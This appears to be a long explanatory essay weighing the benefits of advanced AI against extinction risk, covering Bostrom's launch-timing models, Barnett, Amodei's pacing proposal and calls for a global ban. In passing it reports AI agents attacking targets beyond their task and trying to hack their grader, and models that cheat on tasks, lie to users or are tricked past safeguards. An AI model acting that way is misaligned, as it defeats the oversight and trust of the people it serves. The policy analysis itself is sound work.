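# The benefits of advanced AI for science, medicine and climate, weighed against catastrophic risk

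## What is being weighed, and in what units

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, including scientific research. Its strongest form, superintelligence, would far exceed the best humans in nearly every field. People who expect such systems to arrive think they will bring cures for most diseases, new materials, and cheap clean energy. Many of them also think these systems could do enormous harm, including causing human extinction. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In the same essay he argues for slowing its development, because people might lose control of it or use it for cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

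Decisions about whether to build advanced AI, how fast, and in what form depend partly on facts, such as how soon it would lead to cures for diseases. They also depend on which benefits and risks one counts, what unit one measures them in, and whose interests one considers.

### Why benefit and danger come together

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) imagines an AI that is much better than humans at most tasks and that its owners can multiply by adding computers. A hundred million top virtual scientists might find cures for cancer and a nearly free source of clean energy. In Jones's example, a data centre full of top virtual biochemists might also invent a virus ten times deadlier than smallpox. Much of the knowledge needed to stop a pathogen is also needed to build one.

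Misuse is only part of the danger, because a system that can run a research programme by itself can also pursue an aim that nobody gave it. Jones quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks, "How do we have power over entities more powerful than us, forever?"

Benefit and danger both grow with AI capability, so they are correlated across possible futures. "Maybe those two things go together," Jones remarked in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR). Suppose there is an even chance that AI progress stalls before it transforms anything, and that an AI able to transform medicine would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. The overall risk is then 5%, but that is the wrong number to set against the full value of the cures, because the cures appear only in the futures where the risk is 10%. One can average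 both the benefit and the risk over all the futures, or average neither, but averaging only the risk makes the danger look half as large as it should.

Capability alone does not determine risk, though. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to picturing AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. Two equally capable systems can differ in how carefully their developers trained them, how well anyone can inspect their inner workings, and whether the developers hold a model back when something looks wrong. If that is right, any single number for "the risk of advanced AI" depends on an unstated assumption about who builds it and under what rules.

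### Existential catastrophe and lesser disasters

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people and was far from an existential catastrophe. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would also be far from existential. Even a pandemic that killed half of humanity might not qualify, because the four billion survivors could rebuild.

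Existential catastrophes are distinguished by their permanence, so they need not kill anyone. A worldwide dictatorship that could never be overthrown would qualify, and so would a world in which AI systems permanently held power and left people with no say. Formal models mostly leave such cases out. Jones models the catastrophe as extinction, and so does the philosopher Bostrom (2026) in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, whose simplest model has an AI launch end either in success or in immediate universal death. This keeps the arithmetic manageable, but an expert's estimate of "existential catastrophe" may include bad futures with survivors, so it can't be used directly in these models.

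### Expected value

Expected value is the usual way to compare a likely gain with an unlikely disaster. It is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a technology has a 99% chance of saving 100 million lives and a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected gain is 99 million lives and the expected loss is 80 million, for a net gain of 19 million. If the chances were 98% and 2% instead, the expected gain would fall to 98 million lives and the expected loss would double to 160 million, for a net loss of 62 million.

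The risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead still raises expected welfare. In this example it is about 1.2%, but it rises to about 11% if the technology would save a billion lives. For comparison, the median AI researcher in a large survey that Jones cites put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

Plain expected value ignores how people feel about gambles. Bostrom gives the example of a coin flip that doubles your remaining life on heads and kills you immediately on tails. If you have 40 years left and heads also adds a bonus year, the flip raises your expected remaining life from 40 years to 40.5, but few people would take it. Economists account for this by valuing each extra year or dollar less than the one before, and how quickly that value falls matters a great deal.

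### Lives, life-years and quality

The example above counted lives, which treats the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old as equal losses. Counting life-years instead weights each death by the years the person would otherwise have lived. Bostrom estimates an average of 40 remaining years per person by subtracting the median age (a little over 30) from global life expectancy (about 73) and rounding. The death of everyone now alive would therefore be a loss of about 320 billion life-years.

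Changing the unit also changes which benefits look large. A cure for one cancer may save an 80-year-old's life but add only a few years before heart disease or dementia ends it, so cures for single diseases look better when counted in lives than in life-years. Treating ageing itself looks better in life-years. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07%, average remaining life would be about 1,400 years (1 divided by 0.0007). Bostrom's results depend heavily on that figure, which assumes that superintelligence could keep people this healthy, and no trial or prototype supports that assumption.

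The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, weights each year of life by how good it is. A year in full health counts as 1. If a health economist weights a year with some illness at 0.7, ten such years count as 7 QALYs, and a treatment that relieved the illness without extending life would gain 3. The scale normally stops at full health, but Bostrom extends it in some of his calculations, where life after a successful launch is twice as good as life today. No one can measure that weight, because no one has lived such a life.

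### Putting a price on risk

The value of a statistical life expresses avoided deaths in money. It is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The figure describes only how they trade money against small risks, and doesn't imply that any of them would agree to die for $10 million.

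US agencies that write safety rules value a life at about $10 million, and Jones applies that figure to AI. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than the country's annual output per person, which was $90,012 in 2025 according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic product per capita* series. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, which raises the payment to $142,000. The payment can reasonably exceed a year's income because it protects all the decades a person has left, which Jones values at about 180 years of average consumption.

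The number comes from choices about tiny risks and can't be scaled up indefinitely. At a 50% risk of death, the same formula implies that each person would pay $5 million to avoid the risk, but hardly anyone has that much. The number also rises with income. The Department of Transportation's figure was $9.1 million for 2012, and the department has since raised it only to keep up with prices and real incomes. By the same logic, people in poor countries get a lower value, which is awkward when measuring a disaster that would strike everyone.

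Governments also change how they value life and health. Under guidance from 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission valued a minor's life at twice an adult's, but it went back to a single value in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. A month earlier, the US Environmental Protection Agency decided to stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution, as Feldscher (2026) reported in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*.

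### Discounting

A cure that arrives in 50 years is worth less to most people than one that arrives tomorrow. Analysts express this with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which later benefits count for less than earlier ones. Small differences in the rate compound into large ones, as a benefit worth $1 million in 50 years' time shows:

| Yearly rate | Where it is in use | Value today of $1 million in 50 years |
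|---|---|---|
| 2% | Default in the US guidance of 2023, since withdrawn | $372,000 |
| 3% | Lower rate in the US guidance of 2003; Bostrom's "medium" rate | $228,000 |
| 3.5% | UK government | $179,000 |
| 7% | Default in the US guidance of 2003 | $34,000 |

The US rates come from Circular A-4, the White House budget office's manual for judging regulations. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* notes that the final 2023 revision set the default at 2%. The office rescinded that revision in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 version. Cordes (2026), one of the revision's peer reviewers, recounts this history in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. The return to the 2003 version cut the official default value of the same future benefit by about nine-tenths.

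These rates combine two reasons for discounting, which the British figure separates. It includes 1.5% for pure time preference, which means caring less about something simply because it comes later. It then adds 2% because the government expects people to grow 2% richer each year, and an extra pound does less for a richer person. If advanced AI raised growth to 10% a year, a possibility Jones has modelled, the same formula would give 11.5%. A discount rate based on today's economy may therefore be wrong for a future that AI has transformed.

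Bostrom discounts years of life using only pure time preference, but the effect is still drastic. Without discounting, a 1,400-year life is worth 35 lives of 40 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, with a constant yearly chance of death in each case, it is worth less than two of them, because almost all of its extra years are too far in the future to count for much.

### Whose interests count

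The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. The impersonal view also counts the welfare of everyone who might come to exist. The two views have similar implications for most public decisions, but they differ on extinction. Extinction would prevent every later generation from being born, and only the impersonal view counts the welfare those generations would have had.

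A 1% risk of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives among the 8 billion people alive today. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, a conservative assumption by the standards of this literature, the expected loss on the impersonal view grows by 10 billion lives, and people alive today account for less than 1% of the total. Delay matters more on the person-affecting view, where much of the harm of waiting falls on people who die before a cure arrives and lose everything it could have given them. On the impersonal view, a decade's delay is a small loss compared with even a slight increase in the chance of a long future.

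Bostrom uses the person-affecting view in his calculations and leaves the impersonal view to later work. Jones also begins with the selfish interests of people alive today, then adds a separate term for future generations. He notes that this term is easy to write down, but that giving it a value raises hard philosophical questions.

### The world without advanced AI

Not building advanced AI would also do harm. About 170,000 people die every day, as Bostrom stresses, or some 62 million a year, most of them from ageing and disease. At that rate, it takes about 130 years for as many people to die as are alive today. The daily toll is an upper limit on the deaths advanced AI could prevent, since medicine will keep improving without it and no drug can prevent some deaths.

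The 62 million deaths imply a background mortality, or yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes, of about 0.8% across the world's population. Bostrom converts his average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of death each year, roughly three times as high. This gives the right average length of life but overstates deaths in the first years of any delay.

The climate will keep warming as long as the world emits more carbon dioxide than it removes, and policy can make matters better or worse. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that repealing US standards for cars and power plants will cause about $780 billion in harm from extra air pollution, in addition to the lost climate benefits.

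Civilisation also faces other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Bostrom expects this background risk to rise as powerful technologies other than AI appear, while Jones assumes it is small enough to make little difference to his results. The disagreement affects timing, because the more dangerous the world is without advanced AI, the greater the expected loss from each year of waiting.

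The debate has four positions. Bostrom calculates that people alive today have so much to gain from building advanced AI soon that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting, with at most a short pause before full deployment in many of his scenarios. Amodei argues for pacing, which means slowing capability gains, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. Others would stop first. One is the forecaster Lifland (2026), who argues in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown. A fourth group thinks specialised or less powerful AI could deliver most of the medical and scientific benefits without superintelligence.

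## The case for building advanced AI soon despite the risk

Bostrom thinks it is wrong to compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, as its opponents sometimes do. A person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but everyone alive today will die under present conditions, most of them within a few decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

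He prefers the analogy of a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but a patient who survives gains many years in better health. Accepting that risk can be sensible, depending on how many years the operation would add, how good they would be, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available later.

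The comparison fits some people better than others. The heart patient has months to live, while the average person alive today has about 40 years. For a healthy 30-year-old, launching superintelligence now would be more like having dangerous surgery for a disease that won't become serious until middle age.

### The go/no-go model

Bostrom's simplest model has only two options, which are to launch superintelligence immediately or never to launch it. Average remaining life is again 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, expected remaining life after launching is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy when

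(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

At a 90% risk of extinction, for example, expected remaining life would be 140 years, three and a half times what it is now.

The general version also takes account of how good life is. Let m₀ be the yearly chance of death without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. With a constant yearly chance of death m, life expectancy is 1/m, so quality-adjusted life expectancy is q/m. Launching is better when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, which rearranges to

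x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Bostrom works out the highest extinction risk at which launching still pays for two lifespans and three levels of quality:

| Remaining life after a successful launch | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the second row, superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat. The threshold is still one in three, far above the 5% or 10% that the median AI researcher gave in the survey Jones cites. At a 10% risk, average remaining life would have to rise only from 40 years to about 44.4 for the gamble to break even. So the argument holds even without 1,400-year lives, as long as the risk of extinction is fairly low and everybody gains a few extra years.

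The 97% figure, however, depends heavily on a life expectancy of 1,400 years, which Bostrom conceded he had picked "somewhat arbitrarily" when discussing his paper on LessWrong, a forum where people debate AI risk. He wanted to show that life expectancy goes up even at high levels of risk, because he had seen opponents of AI suggest the opposite. The figure also values a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. Discounting future years at 3% adds 0.03 to both m₀ and m₁, which lowers the threshold in the first cell of the table from 97% to about 44%.

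### Priority for the old, the sick and the poor

Some people have far fewer than the average of 40 years left to live, and others have far more. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. An 80-year-old who would otherwise live another 8 years would gain years of life on average at any extinction risk below 71%. For a child with 70 years left, the threshold would be 22%. Someone whose life is miserable now also has less to lose than someone who is comfortable, and may have more to gain.

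Many moral philosophers hold that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a view known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favors launching advanced AI sooner, because the old and the sick can't wait for the risk to fall, and the poor and unhappy would gain most from a world of abundance.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries are less able to wait for advanced AI because they have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. Life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries, a gap that the poorest countries' younger populations only partly offset. Kuruc and Manley, who argue for more research on slowing ageing, write that it causes most death and chronic disease even in the least developed regions. Their argument supports the value of slowing ageing, but it gives no reason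 to risk extinction to do so.

It is less obvious that the old are worse off than the young, since an 80-year-old has already had far more life than a child, who might deserve priority for that reason. Bostrom considers a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim merely because he has lived for less time so far. He thinks it makes more sense to compare the total length of their lives, which is the same here. If life expectancy in rich countries keeps rising as it has recently, people now around 80 will have the shortest total lives, since younger people will benefit from more decades of medical progress. That again favours developing AI sooner. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates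 the comparison, and Bostrom does not claim to know the result.

A more serious difficulty is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view. On this view it is bad to die before about 70, but living well beyond that age adds little, like pouring more water into a full cup. The old would then gain little from longer lives, and the young could lose most of what matters to them. Suppose a 30-year-old can expect to live through 37 of the 40 years before she turns 70. If AI gave her the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for that whole period, she could expect about 39.4. If only those years count and their quality stays the same, launching AI is worthwhile for her only if the extinction risk is below about 6%, compared with 97% in the original model. Bostrom agrees that the full-cup view would make the best launch date significantly later.

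He thinks the view confuses old age with the illness, pain, loneliness and loss of friends that now come with it. If people of 90 and their friends and families all had the health of 20-year-olds, it is hard to see why their lives should stop being worth extending. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. Their relatives and other surrogates had expected them to give up more time, and patients who were still alive a year later would give up even less.

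This is good evidence against the idea that life after 70 has little value, but much weaker evidence about the value of life after 200. The patients were deciding about months within a single year, and someone could want very much to reach 90 but care only mildly about living from 900 to 1,000. Bostrom allows for this in later models by giving each additional year less value than the one before. This makes the best launch date somewhat later but doesn't remove the case for accepting risk.

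### Barnett's argument from people alive today

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but bases it on what AI could do for "billions of people alive today". He expects it to bring them faster medical progress, much greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. He sets aside effects over millions or billions of years because he argues that short-term consequences are "the only consequences we can predict with any meaningful degree ...". He points out that experts cannot agree on what a housing policy will do over 20 or 30 years, even with plenty of data.

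He also disputes that extinction caused by AI would be as great a loss as Bostrom described in a 2003 essay about future generations. An asteroid could end all intelligent life on Earth, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive and might build a civilisation of their own. Barnett considers this a disaster for the eight billion people who would die, but he does not think it would destroy the value of the whole future. He therefore weighs those eight billion lives against the lives that faster medicine could save.

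Barnett would accept some delay. He thinks a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but a ten-year delay that cut it by one point would not. Arithmetic supports both judgements if one counts only people now alive. Ten percentage points of eight billion people is 800 million lives, compared with about 62 million deaths in a year. One percentage point is 80 million lives, compared with about 620 million deaths in a decade. (Barnett estimates nearly a billion deaths over the decade, which is too high at current death rates.) Delay breaks even when each year of it reduces the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. That figure assumes superintelligence would have saved everyone who dies in the meantime, so the true figure is lower.

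In an earlier essay, *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions*, Barnett (2025) wrote that for people who think the risk of extinction is low, "such as below 15%", "accelerating AI development appears to be the more pragmatic ...". He agreed that delay would be rational for someone who thought extinction likely. His position therefore depends far more on the facts about risk than Bostrom's go/no-go model does.

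On those facts, Barnett thinks that the chance of AI causing extinction is very low and that delay would do little to reduce it. He observes that aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer mainly because people used them widely, found out what went wrong and fixed it. He believes current AI models have improved in the same way, and he sees no empirical basis for thinking that their good behaviour is a deception.

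Most technologies have become safer as people learned from accidents. A plane crash kills at most a few hundred people, and investigators can then examine the wreckage. But if the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the design. Barnett's argument works if less serious failures reliably come first and developers have time to act on them. A reader of his post argued that society adapts to a technology as it spreads, and that adapting is harder when change is very fast. Learning by use may therefore be a reason for steady progress rather than acceleration.

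### Whether the extra years arrive, and for whom

In Bostrom's go/no-go model, the death rate drops on the day superintelligence is launched, but real treatments take time to develop, test and distribute. Bostrom himself notes that medical discoveries by AI systems just short of superintelligence would have to go through long clinical trials before reaching most of the world, yet his main calculation includes no such delay after superintelligence.

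A delay between launch and rejuvenation changes the threshold little. If rejuvenation arrived 20 years after the launch, and people kept dying at the model's rate until then, launching would still raise average life expectancy at any extinction risk below about 95%, because the survivors would gain centuries of life. But about four in ten of the people alive at the launch would die before the treatment came, disproportionately the old and sick. A delay therefore weakens the argument from priority much more than the argument from average life expectancy.

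Unequal access matters more. One LessWrong commenter asked why the model assumes that everyone gets a longer life. Suppose only one person in a hundred gets 1,400 more years and everyone else still gets 40. Average remaining life would be 53.6 years, so launching would raise the average at any extinction risk up to 25%, even though 99 people in a hundred would be taking that risk for no benefit.

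Other commenters pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. A small group might use superintelligence to rule everyone else permanently, or to keep people in servitude. Bostrom's formula doesn't account for such outcomes, because it assigns a positive quality to life after a successful launch. If the only bad outcome were 1,400 years of misery, each year as bad as a normal year is good, the threshold would be about 49%, half the threshold for extinction. Bostrom also suggests that people could tolerate an even higher probability of misaligned superintelligence, meaning one with aims its makers did not intend, because it might not kill everyone. But survival would be a benefit only if the survivors' lives were worth living.

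The model also depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence. If other research lowered everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, m₀ would equal m₁, and with no difference in quality, no risk of extinction would be worth taking. A commenter objected that Bostrom modelled such breakthroughs without estimating how likely they are. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch preferable, but that it has been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers a reason to start any pause as late as possible.

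### Children, posterity and consent

A higher life expectancy does not by itself make a risk acceptable. Bostrom notes that x in his model can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The formula therefore gives the same score to a 97% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Few people would agree to the second, yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's survival should think the first is worse, because it will probably leave no one alive. A defender can fairly answer that killing people is morally different from allowing a risky technology to go ahead, but this answer relies on moral considerations missing from the calculation.

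In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström makes the fullest case against Bostrom's paper. He objects that it counts only people who exist now and, for the most part, only their well-being. The analysis leaves out his concern for future generations, even though he is an existing person. He suspects that most people would be appalled to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, and he thinks their most likely answer would not be 95%, 20% or even 1%. He offers no survey to support this guess, but Bostrom has none showing that people would accept such risks either.

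Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a young man might want an earlier one for his parents' sake. Bostrom expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. But this reasoning covers only relatives who are already alive, and leaves out people's wishes to have descendants and for humanity to continue.

Even modest concern for future generations makes a large difference to when people would choose to launch advanced AI. One LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's model of launch timing, starting from a 20% risk that safety work cuts by a tenth each year. A purely self-interested population would wait about 8 months. People willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations would wait 11 years. By then the risk would have fallen to about 6%, and they could still expect to live for about 1,000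 years.

Bostrom said on LessWrong that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", where rival moral theories each have some influence, and thinks it is worth working out what each theory implies. He added that governments, in practice, act more as if they served their living citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever exist. A critic replied that people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to extinction. Both points are right, so most people's actual concerns lie somewhere between the go/no-go model and giving equal weight to all possible people.

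Häggström also objects that a heart patient chooses whether to have the operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he considers consent from a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable minimum and criticises Bostrom for not discussing it. When a commenter raised a similar objection to the surgery analogy, Bostrom replied that one can analyse a patient's options without deciding on the patient's behalf. Bostrom also expects the real decision to come from processes that are neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate, so he is more interested in how people might influence them.

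Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Häggström calls Bostrom's choice of perspective a deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion that policymakers may still take from the paper. This criticism has some merit, because Bostrom's abstract says that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting", and a busy reader could easily miss how much that claim depends on counting only existing people.

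Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than the 97% threshold suggests. He would move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible, then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully, though he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. His case for speed also depends on how dangerous life is now. He wrote on LessWrong that if people could somehow become safe from ordinary death and from the collapse of civilisation, the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace of AI development".

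## The case for slowing down or stopping first

People who want to slow or stop the development of advanced AI mostly agree with Bostrom about what it could do for medicine, but disagree about how urgent it is. If a cure for dementia arrives two years late, the people who die of dementia in those two years miss it, but everyone after them still benefits. If AI kills everyone, nobody is left to benefit, and Yudkowsky stressed in a 2023 essay for TIME that there would be no second try after such a mistake.

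Amodei argues from this premise for slowing down. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for stopping, as does the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for.

### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei has personal reasons to want cures quickly. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In 2024 he argued that AI could fit decades of biological progress into a few years, and he still expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten. He thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to act as agents or to deceive people in any serious way. Studying alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend) on them felt to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

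Two developments in 2026 changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Amodei writes that this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, though the amount of code is only a rough measure of research progress. Many people in the industry share the worry. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

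The other development was an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By Amodei's account, the agents went after targets that had nothing to do with their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. They did little damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same disregard for instructions could have done catastrophic harm, and that milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

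Such models at least give researchers real misbehaviour to study. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. He doesn't say by how many percentage points, but under Barnett's method, a two-year delay would break even if it reduced the risk by about 1.6 points.

Amodei expects the extra time to help because he thinks the outcome of AI depends more on people's choices than on luck. He writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that carefully built AI can help defend against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He also thinks one careful company can improve the others. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, which then tend to take more interest in the practice. He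 admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work will be enough. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers the industry's best standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. The success of safeguards on current models is evidence that care helps, but it can't show how much care a far more capable system would need.

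### What the proposed law would do

Amodei's November essay outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. Lifland quotes the details and supports the first three. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee, which Anthropic has already begun to arrange.

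The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A regulator could make the wait much longer. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of dangerous models. Lifland agrees, but warns that these decisions will involve contested judgements because the science of risk assessment is still weak. He would prefer to pace AI by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research.

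Amodei's proposal would let states pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that followed the rules could still be sued for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly supports both points.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, and Amodei said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The company has also postponed its next large training run by six weeks. Lifland's group estimated how far each measure would push back dangerous capabilities:

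| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days' wait for every company | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14 days' wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same milestones |
| Six-week postponement of one training run, while research continues | 2 to 3 days |

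These figures come from the group's own forecasting model and are very uncertain. The estimate for the longer wait is generous, since it assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, but it is still well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. An even longer wait, or a regulator willing to block models, could make up the difference, so the figures are stronger evidence against the opening offer than against pacing itself.

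Häggström argues for stopping rather than slowing down. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to about 50. Written after the November essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) revises the 50 to 85 and repeats that the driver needs to stop the car.

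Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland would prevent anyone from building AI that could threaten human existence until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. So while the evidence is unclear, Amodei would allow careful development that Lifland would forbid.

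### The case for a global ban

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that science could one day cure cancer, heart disease and the diseases of ageing, and that smarter-than-human AI could help. But they reject the idea that humanity must take the gamble now or lose those benefits forever. They expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, so in their view rushing would not bring the cures sooner.

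Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, give some of the reasons for this pessimism in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Developers build a modern AI system by running an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well. No one can read the system's goals from those numbers or set the goals by hand. Despite developers' best efforts, models still cheat on tasks and lie to users, and people can still trick them into giving forbidden answers. If developers can't fix these faults in systems too weak to do lasting harm, the argument goes, they have little reason to expect success with a system whose first serious failure would be fatal. This is a good reason to doubt current methods, but it doesn't establish the near-certainty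 of extinction that Yudkowsky and Soares assert. Scher and colleagues say they are offering intuitions rather than a full defence.

Their draft treaty would limit how much computing power anyone can use to train an AI, and would ban research aimed at superintelligence. Both measures are necessary because AI improves through better algorithms as well as more computing. The computing needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, developers would need about 240 times less computing, and a limit that was safe at the start would by then be too high. Under the treaty, people could still use existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

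The United States and China would lead the agreement, and inspectors would monitor the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that very few companies can make these chips and that the largest data centres are hard to hide. They stress that their proposals are first drafts. Scher and colleagues concede large drawbacks: the world would give up some benefits of AI, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers.

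The ban would last for decades. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that the world has gone eighty years without a large-scale nuclear war, and suggest that another eighty years before superintelligence "might well be enough". Eighty years is twice the average remaining life of people now alive. Most of today's adults would die before cures delayed that long arrived, though later generations could still benefit from them.

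Whether so long a wait is worthwhile depends on how high the risk is. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that nuclear power regulators act against far smaller risks. But by Barnett's calculation, removing a 10% risk makes up for a delay of only about 13 years, or somewhat longer if superintelligence would not have saved everyone who died in the meantime. A ban of several decades needs a further justification, such as a much higher risk, concern for future generations, or the view that no one may impose such a risk on everyone.

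### Pausing first, then negotiating

The AI Futures Project also wants to stop AI development, but it has a plan for resuming. Lifland wants the United States to pause early to gain time and to show China that it is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. The United States would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and would then go as slowly as it could without losing.

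The deals Lifland considers acceptable include the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues and "Plan A", a detailed scenario his group set out in July. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Companies make all their AI research public so that governments can see what is happening and dozens of firms can catch up with the leaders. Rodriguez and Cox note that the economy would still grow extremely fast during the slowdown, so some benefits would arrive before 2040.

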